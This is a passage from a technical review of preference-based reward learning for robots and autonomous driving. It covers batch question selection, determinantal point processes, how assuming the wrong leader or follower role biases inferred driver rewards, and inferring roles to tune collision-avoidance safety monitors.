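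The proof makes the same assumptions as the one-at-a-time proof, and also ignores errors from the simplified belief update and from using a random pool of trajectories. Like the earlier guarantee, it concerns volume rather than information. It gives greedy selection and successive elimination the same bound, so the support for varied batches comes from the experiments, not the proof.

### Faster questions in simulation

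Bıyık and Sadigh tested the methods on a simple linear system and five simulated tasks: driving a car, landing a spacecraft, getting a car up a hill, swimming, and tossing a ball towards baskets. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of a simulated person's true weights.

| Task | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
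| Driving | 79.2 | 5.3 to 5.7 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 to 4.2 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 to 4.0 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8 to 4.1 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.8 to 4.3 |

All four batch methods took about the same time, so greedy selection has little speed advantage to offset its redundant questions. On the linear system, the ranking from best to worst was successive elimination, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy. Greedy selection was significantly worse than the other three, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoids (p < 0.05). The other differences were not significant. In the other environments the batch methods performed similarly, except in the mountain car and tossing tasks, where successive elimination did best.

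One-at-a-time selection learned the most per question on the linear system, as expected, but did poorly on the lunar lander and tossing tasks. Bıyık and Sadigh think its continuous search got stuck on poor questions in those tasks. The batch methods avoided that search by choosing from the ready-made pool.

The timings are also somewhat unfair, as Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge, because the batch methods' times leave out building the pool. They argue that one-at-a-time selection would still be slow with a pool, because it would have to resample the belief after every answer. The saving also looks smaller once the person's answering time is included. If each answer takes 15 seconds, batches of driving questions save time overall only if they need fewer than about 4.6 times as many questions as one-at-a-time selection. If answering time is ignored, the limit is about 14 times as many.

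### Ten people and 150 questions

Ten people then answered 150 questions each on the driving task and another 150 on the tossing task. Successive elimination chose all the questions.

About 70 answers were enough to learn weights that produced safe and sensible driving when the car's speed was fixed and the computer chose only the steering. Most participants' weights were similar, but two people cared somewhat less about avoiding collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The robot's estimates for these two people were also less certain.

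Tossing took about 100 answers but revealed clearer differences between people. Three people preferred the nearer basket, while others preferred the farther one. Some of those who preferred the farther basket would settle for the nearer one, but others would rather see a long throw that missed both, because it was at least aimed at the right basket.

The tossing results suggest that the method can distinguish people's preferences. The driving results are less informative because the researchers had told everyone to aim for safe and efficient driving. The figures of 70 and 100 are rough because they come from the researchers' judgement of when the behaviour looked right. Nobody answered questions from another method for comparison.

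### Balancing variety and information with determinants

Successive elimination compares only two questions at a time. The 2024 paper's main method selects the batch as a whole using a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that gives higher probability to sets whose members differ from each other.

The method starts with a table L that has a row and a column for each question:

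L_ij = q_i^γ × q_j^γ × s_ij, where s_ij = exp(−|ϕ_i − ϕ_j|² / 2σ²)

Here q_i is question i's information gain if asked alone, and s_ij is the similarity of questions i and j, which is 1 for identical questions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ gives more importance to information, and σ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions. For a batch of two, this is:

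q_i^(2γ) × q_j^(2γ) × (1 − s_ij²)

The last factor is zero when the two questions are identical, however informative each would be. In the eight-question example with γ = 1 and σ = 3, the pair of questions 1 and 4 is about 8.6 times as probable as the pair 1 and 2.

Finding the most probable batch is again too hard, so Biyik and colleagues build it step by step. They start with the highest-scoring question and keep adding the one that makes the determinant largest. In the example, this gives questions 1, 4 and 5, whereas successive elimination chose 8 instead of 5. This method picks 5 because it scores higher than 8 and is different enough from 1 and 4.

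They tested the method with 100 simulated people on each of five tasks, replacing the mountain car with a Fetch robot arm. The method learned significantly faster than every other batch method (p < 0.005) on all tasks except the lunar lander, where successive elimination was best. The ranking from best to worst was determinantal point process, successive elimination, a direct search for the best joint information gain, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy. The direct search optimized the right objective, but it was given only as much time as the slowest of the other methods, which was apparently too little. Choosing a driving question took about 3 seconds in a batch and 36 seconds one at a time.

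The new method's advantage was shown only with simulated people, who never made mistakes. The paper's study with real people used successive elimination instead.

An earlier version, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019), extends the b × ln(1/ε) guarantee to this method because it also starts each batch with the question expected to remove the most volume. But it is only certain to start with that question if γ is above zero. In the paper's experiments, γ was tuned to 0 for driving. Every question in the shortlist then counts equally, so the first choice is arbitrary and the proof no longer applies.

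### Batches since then

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers rarely try to choose varied batches, because of the computation involved. Robotics researchers still often choose one question at a time, as Merker and colleagues did in 2026. In classification, Hu and Mussmann (2025) observe in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* that BatchBALD is also computationally demanding, but that taking the highest-scoring examples instead greatly reduces performance.

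Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the batch size vary. Their robot collects pairs of trajectories without asking anything until the pairs promise enough new information. It then chooses questions that make the following quantity large:

log det(V + Σ ϕϕᵀ)

The matrix V records which feature differences earlier questions have covered, so the robot favours directions it has asked little about. Reversing the sign of ϕ leaves ϕϕᵀ unchanged, so a question and its swapped copy correctly count as the same. Choosing questions one after another achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the method performed about as well as learning from the true reward and needed far fewer answers than versions that chose questions differently. A program generated the answers from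 the true reward, so this result is also not evidence about real people.

A criterion of this kind can select questions without using any answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested such a version in batches of 50, using recorded preferences between responses from language models. This version did well early on but then improved little because it didn't take earlier answers into account.

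Bıyık and Sadigh suggested starting with small batches and making them larger, since early answers change the belief most. *Determinantal point process sampling for bioacoustic active learning* (2026) tested this when choosing which animal sound recordings to label. Growing the batches from 25 to 75 gave an average learning score of 0.502, compared with 0.488 for a constant size of 50. Removing the determinantal point process, which keeps each batch varied, lowered the score further, to 0.464. The idea seems sound, though variety mattered more than batch size in that task.

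### Another car that never reacts

In both papers' driving experiments, the other car follows the same trajectory in every question. The 2017 method could give it a new path each time, but Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the path to make the trajectories more realistic. Fixing the path limits what can be learned from any choice of questions.

Suppose the other car always drives at r = 0.8, and consider two people. One has the merging game's reward with w = 1:

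−(h − 1)² − h·r

The other does not care about the other car and simply dislikes speed:

−(h − 1)² − 0.8h

At r = 0.8 the two rewards are equal for every h, so both people answer every question the same way. But if the other car slowed to 0.2, the first person would want to drive at 0.9 and the second still at 0.6. The learner in the experiments avoids this ambiguity by assumption, because its designers gave it a feature for distance to the other car and fixed how that feature depends on the other car's position. The answers cannot show whether this assumption is right when the other car drives differently.

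Changing the other car's path between questions would distinguish these two people, much as Tung and colleagues change the map to distinguish route preferences.

A preference about how the other car reacts is harder to learn. Suppose a driver also dislikes making the other car slow down, which adds a penalty of c × (1 − r) to the reward. Let w = 0.4, and suppose we ask the driver to compare h = 1 with h = 0.5.

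| Other car | Its speed if h = 1 | Its speed if h = 0.5 | Advantage of h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Reacts with r = 1 − h/4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 − 0.125c |

If the car's behavior is fixed, the penalty is the same in both options and cancels out, so considerate and inconsiderate drivers prefer the faster option equally strongly. If the car reacts, drivers with c above 1 prefer the slower option. This preference is plausible, since Sun and colleagues predicted real lane changes better when they included courtesy in the reward.

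A question can reveal c only if its two options show the other car behaving differently. If the other car follows the same path in both options, the penalty cancels, even if that path changes from one question to the next. The designer therefore has to decide how the other car responds to the car the person is judging. If it takes that car's trajectory as given and chooses its best response, it becomes a follower, and the questions contain a pre-assigned role.

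## How a wrong role distorts the learned reward

Robots that learn from people's driving face the problem of roles, which comparison questions largely avoid. Tian and colleagues, in their paper on learning rewards in multi-agent games, warn that a method with roles fixed in advance needs carefully selected demonstrations, because demonstrations that do not fit the roles can make it learn an incorrect reward.

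This warning rests on several claims, each of which can be disputed. The probability of a driver's behavior depends on both their role and their reward weights, so the same behavior can imply different weights under different roles. Real drivers sometimes lead and sometimes follow, so a method that gives every driver the same role will misjudge some of them, and collecting more data will not correct the error.

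### Why a learner needs some assumption about roles

In the merging game, a driver's best speed balances the benefit of going slightly faster against the added danger. The balance depends on the role:

Follower: 2(1 − h) = w·r

Leader: 2(1 − h) = w·(r − v·h/2)

The left-hand side is the benefit and the right-hand side is the added danger. A leader expects the robot to slow down by v/2 for every unit of extra speed, so going faster adds less danger. The two likelihoods that Tian and colleagues write for following and leading humans peak where these conditions hold. A learner has to choose one likelihood, or a mixture of the two, before it can estimate w from h and r.

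Assuming that neither agent leads does not avoid this problem. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) assumes that the agents act simultaneously and looks for a Nash equilibrium, where each agent takes the other's action as given. The human therefore satisfies the follower's condition. In the merging game, this method would be as wrong about a leading driver's reward as a method that assumes the driver follows.

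A learner also needs some model of how people choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. For example, a careful driver might want to be safe, or might love danger and always do the opposite of what they want. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second explanation, because it is about as simple to describe as the first. The learner therefore needs an assumption that does not come from the data. A role is one such assumption, and the dispute is about whether it is a good one.

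### The merging game in reverse

The Background section worked out how fast a driver with known weights would go. A learner has to work in the other direction. Suppose that the human has w = 1 and leads, and that the robot responds as well as it can:

h = (2 − w)/(2 − w·v), r = 1 − v·h/2

The robot wrongly assumes that the human is following, so it computes w = 2(1 − h)/r. The result depends on v, the weight that the robot itself gives to the danger:

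| Robot's weight on danger, v | Human's speed, h | Robot's speed, r | Human's true w | Inferred w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −2 |

This driver speeds up to be safer. At h = 1 the robot would slow to 0.4, so the product h·r, which stands for danger, would be 0.4. At h = 1.25 the robot slows to 0.25 and the product falls to 0.31. Yet the driver seems not to care about danger at v = 1 and seems to like it at v = 1.2.

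Dividing the leader's condition by r gives the error in general:

inferred w = true w × (2 − 1/r)

The error depends only on how far the robot slowed down. There is no error if the robot stayed at speed 1. If it slowed to half speed, it estimates the driver's safety weight as zero, and below half speed the estimate is negative. The robot can then rank a more careful driver as more reckless. At v = 1.2, for example, it infers −0.4 for a leading driver whose true weight is 0.5, and −2 for one whose true weight is 1.

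The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the robot leads at v = 0.5, so that r = 1 and a human with w = 1 follows at h = 0.5. A learner that takes this human for a leader solves the equation for h above and gets:

w = 2(1 − h)/(1 − v·h) = 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33

A leader could have counted on the robot to yield, so a person who slowed this much anyway appears to care a great deal about the danger. If a planner uses the inferred weight on danger to predict how a follower will react to a robot at full speed, it predicts that the follower will slow to 0.33, but the person would actually slow only to 0.5. Mistaking followers for leaders can therefore make a robot too bold. The opposite mistake makes the robot underestimate how readily people will yield if it does not back down.

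These errors are likely to matter in practice, because robots that work near people usually have strong reasons to yield to avoid a collision. The drone in Sagheb and colleagues' experiment backed off every time somebody came close. The errors are small when the robot hardly yields. At v = 0.1, it infers 0.97 for a leading human, which is close enough for most purposes.

### When the follower assumption is harmless, and when even the right role is no help

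The follower formula gives the correct weight whenever the person takes the robot's action as given, whether the robot is leading or the two are at a Nash equilibrium. It fails when the person chooses a speed to change the robot's action.

Inferring w correctly requires the person to know what the robot will do. Somebody who slows to 0.5 expecting r = 1, but then meets a robot at r = 0.8, appears to have w = 1.25. The person must also not be trying to mislead the robot. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a follower with a private type that the leader estimates over several rounds. The follower can distort its early actions to shape that estimate and benefit later. Similarly, a driver who knew that a robot was learning from them could refuse to make room now in the hope of getting more room later.

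Even if the robot assumes the correct role, it may learn nothing about w from the human's speed. At v = 1 the leading human's best speed is h = (2 − w)/(2 − w), which is 1 for every w below 2. A very cautious driver with w = 1.5 and a careless one with w = 0.1 both drive as if the road were empty. If they choose noisily, the spread of their speeds still depends slightly on w, but a robot would need many encounters to learn much from it. At v = 0.5 the cautious leader would drive at 0.4 and the careless one at 0.97, so a robot could learn more by yielding less readily, provided that drivers knew about the change.

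This ambiguity also arises outside the merging game. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) describes every set of player cost parameters that would produce an observed Nash equilibrium, and its numerical examples show that many sets fit. Knowing how the players reason therefore removes one source of error but does not guarantee a unique estimate of their costs.

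### Whether people really take both roles

Traffic rules sometimes decide who leads, which is an argument for fixing roles in advance. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, accept that the order is clear at a junction with signals, or where cars enter in the order they arrive. Some methods also assign roles by a rule. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) makes the vehicle with the smaller value of a quantity called TCP the leader. But such a rule is only useful for learning if drivers follow it too, and in a lane merge there may be no rule that everybody accepts.

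He, Dong and Li (2025) let either agent lead or follow in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*. Both agents can take the same role at once, and a driver can change role partway through an encounter. They justify the role changes by observing that drivers adjust their intentions as traffic changes. Their demonstration is a simulation, so it cannot show how often real people change roles.

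*Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) provides more direct evidence. Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated car into a lane next to an autonomous car. Before each of the last four trials, the researchers told them that the other car would behave more aggressively, less aggressively, more passively or less passively than they themselves had. The car actually ran the same passive program every time. People merged behind it when they believed it was more aggressive than they were, and ahead of it when they believed it was more passive.

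A robot that always treated these people as followers would have to conclude that their preferences changed between trials. A simpler explanation is that they led when they expected the car to yield and followed otherwise. Geary and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that how much people care about the other driver's reward depends on how considerate they think that driver is. The experiment does not distinguish between the last two explanations, and each person received each message only once. Both explanations still contradict a model with one fixed role and one fixed reward.

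People can also change over a longer period, as Sagheb and colleagues' participants did when they learned to stop yielding. A role that suits someone's first meeting with a robot may therefore be wrong after many more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that each person's way of acting stays fixed.

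### Why more data do not remove the bias

Random errors average out as observations accumulate, but assuming the wrong role shifts the estimate in the same direction every time. Suppose a robot with v = 0.5 observes 100 encounters with leading drivers who all have w = 1, with β = 50. If it assumes they are followers, its estimate of w is about 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.025. The true value is eight standard errors away, and more encounters would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

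Treating people as noisier does not help either. In this game, lowering β widens the bell curve that the robot fits to the speeds but leaves the best-fitting w unchanged. Data from both leaders and followers produce a compromise between the weights that fit each group. If half the drivers lead and the other half follow a leading robot, the best-fitting follower weight is 0.92 at v = 0.5 and 0.8 at v = 1, even though every driver's true weight is 1.

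At v = 1, the robot can also create evidence for its own mistake. It has inferred that w = 0, so it expects the driver to hold speed 1 whatever the robot does, and its best plan is to slow to 0.5. The driver expected the robot to do this and does hold speed 1, so both predictions come true.

Testing the learned weights on new encounters of the same kind would not expose the error. At v = 0.5, a follower with w = 0.8 who meets a robot at speed 0.833 drives at 0.667, the same speed as the leader with w = 1. The difference appears only when the robot changes its behaviour. If the robot stops yielding and drives at r = 1, and the drivers know this, a driver with w = 1 will slow to 0.5, whereas the inferred weights of 0.8, 0 and −2 predict speeds of 0.6, 1 and 2.

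*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which a reward learned with a wrong model of the person still transfers to new environments. The condition is that a single reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment. The error then depends on how wrong the model is. Somebody who is slightly mistaken about the goal or acts a little more randomly than the learner assumes can meet this condition. A leading driver does not meet it, because the follower weight that explains their behaviour is 0.8 with one robot, 0 with another and −2 with a third.

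That failure could also help the learner detect a wrong role. If it compared the same people's behaviour towards several robots and found that no single follower weight fit, that would suggest the role is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits what such comparisons can establish, because even a learner that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation cannot determine the reward unless it restricts the possible planners. Allowing only "leads" and "follows" is a strong restriction of this kind, and it leaves far less ambiguity than their theorem allows.

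### How the error compares with other wrong models of people

A model of human behaviour can get more than roles wrong. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the common models. If every model is somewhat wrong, a wrong role is a serious objection only if it distorts the learned reward more than the usual errors do.

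*Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that using the wrong model of people can matter more than their irrationality. It compares two learners that observe simulated people with various biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. One learner is given the type of bias, while the other assumes that everybody is noisily optimal. The damage from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between the biases, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. Assuming the wrong role may likewise matter more than the leading behavior, since leading need not be irrational and a leading driver may be perfectly predictable to a learner that is given the role.

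Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that, for any demonstrations with continuous actions, a person could differ arbitrarily little from the assumed model and still cause a squared error in the inferred weights of more than half the largest possible. However, this person would have to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

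Hong and colleagues' second theorem assumes that the logarithm of an action's probability is a sufficiently curved, hill-shaped function of the weights. Roughly, if raising a weight makes someone less likely to choose an action, raising it further cannot make them more likely to choose it. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards how these people actually played.

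This result is a good reason to improve models of people, but it guarantees little when a robot has the role wrong, because the bound is tight only when the model is nearly right. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. In the merging game with β = 50, as v increases from 0.5 to 1, the follower model's divergence from a leading human with w = 1 rises from about 0.4 to 3.3, and the squared error in w rises from 0.04 to 1. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true weights if the model were correct, but at v = 1 the leader's best speed does not identify them.

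Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal human, who simply pursues their objective, from a pedagogic human, who chooses actions that will teach the objective to a robot. Like a leading driver, the pedagogic human takes the robot's reaction into account. Milli and Dragan prove that taking a pedagogic human literally is never worse than assuming that a literal human is teaching. If a literal human starts out with a robot that takes people literally, the pair can never do worse when the human switches to teaching, but they can never do better when the robot wrongly starts to assume that the human is teaching.

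The proof that ranks the two mistakes requires the human and the robot to share the same payoff, so the robot also gains whatever the human gains by anticipating it. Two merging drivers do not share a payoff, and in the merging game the human gains by leading while the robot loses. The ranking therefore does not carry over to merging and cannot justify the follower assumption as the safer default there.

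Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring the objective, and this result does apply here. Their experimental data may contain an example. When people were trying to teach, the pedagogic model predicted their behaviour better than the literal model did, but a robot using it identified the objective slightly less accurately, although this difference was not statistically significant. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about machine learning in general, which is good at matching observed data but offers fewer guarantees about hidden quantities. A driving model can therefore score well on held-out trajectories while its weights misrepresent what drivers want.

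### Screening demonstrations, and why it can be circular

If a method assumes that people follow, its designer can try to give it only demonstrations from followers, but nobody can observe a role directly. The designer could keep only the drivers who visibly gave way, but how much people give way also depends on their reward weights, which the method is meant to learn.

Suppose every driver in a dataset is a follower, the robot always drives at r = 1, and the drivers' weights are evenly spread between 0 and 2. Their speeds are h = 1 − w/2. A designer who wants clear examples of yielding keeps only the drivers who went slower than 0.6. These drivers all have weights above 0.8, so the screening biases the average weight from its true value of 1 up to 1.4. The same screening would also let in some leaders if the dataset contained any, since a leading driver with w = 1.2 who faces a robot with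 v = 0.5 drives at 0.57.

Keeping only the demonstrations that the follower model fits well is no better. The model can fit demonstrations from a leader with w = 1 perfectly but with the wrong weight, as the calculation for v = 0.5 showed.

Screening avoids this circularity if it relies on something other than the behaviour itself. In Sadigh's demonstrations, for example, the other cars followed precomputed routes, so the driver had no reason to lead.

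Telling people which role to take is a weaker safeguard, because some may not behave as the role predicts. Milli and Dragan analysed demonstrations from 60 people in a small grid world. Some had tried only to score points, while others knew that a learner would study what they did. The literal model fit 89.7% of the first group better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the second group better. In a simulated population of 70% pedagogic and 30% literal demonstrators, the accuracy of a robot that assumed everyone was teaching dropped to 90%, whereas a robot that took everyone literally was hardly affected. Researchers who tell people to lead or follow should expect similar exceptions and check for them.

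*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) still estimates a follower's reward from its best response to a known leader, and it models the follower as seeing the leader's action before choosing its own. This is reasonable in some applications, where the design requires the follower to wait for the leader. But if a designer screens out drivers who lead, the robot learns only about drivers who follow, although it will meet both on the road.

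### When both cars expect to lead

A wrong role can also cause a crash, even if both cars know each other's rewards exactly. Geary and Gouk call it a conflict when the players of a leader-follower game compute different equilibria because they are uncertain who leads. In their example, one car is approaching a stationary car and wants to change lanes, but a second car occupies the lane it needs. If the first car leads, it changes lanes and the second gives way. If the second leads, it continues and the first slows down. If each believes it leads, the first changes lanes, the second continues, and they crash.

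The merging game is a milder example. With w = v = 1, a leader drives at 1 and expects the follower to slow to 0.5. If both players lead, both drive at 1 and each receives −1, which is worse than the −0.75 either would have received by following.

Geary and colleagues simulated a similar lane change from many starting positions, with each car planning its trajectory for the equilibrium it expected. Runs lasted at most ten seconds, and those in which the cars collided or got stuck were recorded as taking the full ten seconds.

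| What the cars assume | What they try to do | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Both expect the lane-changing car to lead | It merges ahead and the other yields | 6.25 s |
| Both expect the other car to lead | It continues and the lane-changing car merges behind | 4.87 s |
| Each expects to lead | One merges ahead while the other continues | 9.89 s |
| Each expects to follow | Both yield | 10.0 s |

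When both cars acted as leaders, they almost always failed to finish safely, and when both acted as followers, they never finished. Even when the cars agreed on who led, one that tried to merge ahead from too far back could still cause a collision. In the same researchers' experiments with people, participants told to drive as if in a rush crashed into the autonomous car when it was also driving aggressively.

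Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested conflicting roles on physical cars at one-tenth scale. A yes-or-no setting made each car a leader or a follower. With one of each, the cars crossed an intersection in order. Two followers both stopped, and two leaders collided. Kataria and colleagues had classed the two-leader case as safe in simulation because one car eventually yielded, and they attribute the difference to errors in the physical cars' estimates of position and speed. But the centres of the simulated cars had come within 2.3 centimetres, much less than a car's width, so the simulated cars had arguably collided too.

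In these experiments, the leading car still gave way when the other car crossed at constant speed, because its own collision penalty had become large enough. This safeguard is weaker when both cars are leaders, because each planner predicts that the other car will brake and so estimates less danger in continuing.

Geary and Gouk propose reducing conflict by making cars more considerate. Each car maximises a weighted average of its own reward and the other car's, with weight α on the other car's. In their example, a car prefers to go first if its α is below one half and to give way if it is above. If the two values of α are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the cars disagree about who should go first half the time, whereas purely selfish cars always disagree. In a refined version, where each car also accounts for the other's α, they disagree 39% of the time.

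This requires each car to know the other's α, and a robot would have to estimate a human driver's α from behaviour. A driver who gives way may be considerate, or may expect the robot not to stop. A robot that assumes in advance that every driver is a follower cannot distinguish the two cases.

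## Treating the role as unknown and inferring it from behaviour

A robot can treat whether a person leads or follows as another unknown, instead of deciding it in advance. It can start with a belief, such as 50% for each role, and update that belief as it watches the person move.

Tian and colleagues do this with the two likelihoods from the Background section, one for a following human and one for a leading human. They also treat the person's rationality β as unknown, so the robot keeps a belief over combinations of role and β:

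b_new(role, β) ∝ b_old(role, β) × P(h | r, role, β)

If someone's movements fit neither role, the best remaining explanation is a low β, meaning the game explains little of their behaviour. So β also measures how much the robot should trust its model.

In the merging game, suppose the robot knows that w = 1 and v = 0.5, and drives at r = 1. The human's most likely speed is then 0.5 as a follower and 0.667 as a leader. The robot considers both roles, each with β = 50 or β = 2, and assigns a prior probability of 25% to each of the four combinations.

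| Human's speed | Follower, β = 50 | Leader, β = 50 | Either role, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.667 | 16.9% | 58.6% | 24.5% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

One observation at a role's most likely speed makes that role only about three times as probable as the other, so the robot needs several observations to infer the role. In the last row, the human drives as if the road were empty, and the robot stops relying on either version of the game.

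How much the robot learns also depends on its own speed. When the robot's speed r is 2/3, a follower's most likely speed is also 2/3, so the robot learns almost nothing about the role.

### Why a leading human is harder to model

To turn rewards into probabilities, the robot has to sum exp(β × reward) over every trajectory the human could have driven. The robot's own trajectory stays fixed throughout this sum if the human is following, but if the human is leading, the robot responds differently to each possible human trajectory. It has to solve a separate optimisation problem to find each response.

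The merging game avoids this difficulty because the robot's reply has a formula, 1 − h/4. Real driving has no such formula, and Tian and colleagues note that the nesting also rules out the quadratic approximation Sadigh used for followers. They replace the infinite set of trajectories with a finite sample, generated from simple curves for acceleration and steering, and restrict β to 0.1, 1 and 20.

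### From a belief to a safety margin

Tian and colleagues use the belief in a safety monitor, a program that takes over from the robot's planner just before a collision becomes unavoidable. The usual monitor treats the human as an opponent who may do anything their car can physically do. It computes every situation in which such an opponent could force a collision, however well the robot brakes and steers. This is safe, but the monitor intervenes so often that the robot may never complete a merge.

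The new monitor does the same calculation but guards against a smaller set of human controls. To choose that set, the robot predicts how likely each human trajectory is, averaging over its belief about the role and β. It discards trajectories with a probability below 0.001, and the hardest acceleration, braking and turning in the rest become the limits of the set.

If the person is clearly giving way, the limits are narrow and the robot can continue. If the belief shifts to the lowest β, all the trajectories become about equally likely, and the limits widen until the robot is again guarding against nearly all of them.

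Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions with each of three types of driver, on a roundabout and on a highway. The table gives the override rate, or how often the safety controller was in charge.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, new monitor | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the leader-follower game rationally | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
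| Plays it with mistakes | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions with either monitor. The new monitor raised the robot's reward by 15% to 28% with the drivers who played the game, and barely changed it with the driver who ignored the robot.

Two further tests each removed one part of the method. A version that inferred the role but always trusted its model collided in 25% of roundabout encounters with the driver who ignored the robot, so a robot that infers roles also needs to detect when neither role fits. Another version kept the confidence estimate but assumed that people never react to robots. It had no collisions with a rational driver, but its override rate was 24.7, about as high as the worst-case monitor's.

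In these simulations, the robot's planner still treated every human as a follower, and only the safety monitor used the inferred role. The experiments therefore test role inference as a way to decide when to intervene. They don't show whether a robot would drive better if it planned with the inferred role.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 two-car interactions from recorded traffic, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The new monitor guarded against a much smaller set of situations than the worst-case monitor and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. It still flagged some interactions that real drivers had chosen. The recordings do not show which driver was the leader, so they cannot be used to confirm that the inferred roles were right.

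### Tracking who leads with a particle filter

Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, allow the leader to change during an encounter. They use a particle filter, which represents a belief as many guesses, called particles. Each particle is a guess about both cars' positions and speeds and about which car is leading.

At every time step, each particle has a 2% chance of switching to the other leader. The computer then solves a leader-follower game from the particle's previous state, with that particle's leader in charge, to predict where the cars are now. It gives more weight to particles whose predictions are closer to a noisy measurement. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the computer draws a new set from the existing particles, favouring those with more weight. The probability that a car is leading is the total weight of the particles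 in which it is the leader.

Tian and colleagues solve open-loop games, while Khan and Fridovich-Keil solve feedback games, in which both agents can respond to the current situation at each step. Feedback games have a known solution when the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. For other games, the algorithm approximates the motion as linear and the costs as quadratic around its current guess, solves the approximate game, moves part of the way towards that solution, and repeats. It converged in all 100 trials on a game with more realistic motion, after an average of 1,133 iterations.

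They first tested the filter on a game with a known leader. The shepherd leads and wants a sheep to be near a barn, while the sheep wants to be near the shepherd. Across 100 simulations, the filter initially rated the sheep as the more likely leader. From about 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, it correctly gave the shepherd a high probability of leading, but after 4.5 seconds its estimate was completely uncertain.

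Khan and Fridovich-Keil explain both failures. The filter looked only 1.5 seconds ahead, so the predicted paths were nearly straight and carried little information about who was leading. Later, both agents were close to the barn and barely needed to move, so noise hid what remained of their strategies. Looking further ahead would help with the first problem but takes more computation.

They then simulated two driving situations. In the first, one car follows another for 2.5 seconds and then overtakes it, and the filter's estimate of the leader shifts from the front car to the overtaking car. In the second, a car slightly ahead merges first while the other slows down. The filter identifies the merging car as the leader, even though it waits longer than its modelled objective would suggest.

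These results match ordinary expectations about right of way, but neither situation has a true leader to check them against. In the overtaking example, the front car drives at constant speed and applies no controls. It isn't acting to influence anyone, so calling it the leader at first may mean little more than that it is in front. Khan and Fridovich-Keil warn against judging leadership by position. A driver with someone close behind might speed up to placate them, or slow down knowing that the other driver will not risk a crash.

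The method is also too slow to use on the road. In the merge, each of the 100 particles took an average of 1.02 seconds per time step. Khan and Fridovich-Keil propose processing the particles in parallel, but each step would still take about ten times the 0.1-second limit they give for self-driving cars. They therefore also call for a faster game solver.

### Followers who prepare for the worst

Both methods assume that a follower knows what the leader is about to do. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, object that drivers see each other's actions only after a delay. In their model, the follower chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across all the leader's possible actions. The leader expects this and chooses its best response.

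If both cars' speeds in the merging game range from 0 to 1, the worst case for a follower is that the other car drives at 1. A following human therefore chooses 1 − ½ = 0.5, and a following robot chooses 1 − ¼ = 0.75. A leading robot's best response to 0.5 is 0.875, and a leading human's best response to 0.75 is 0.625.

| Human's role | Robot's role | h | r | Human's reward | Robot's reward |
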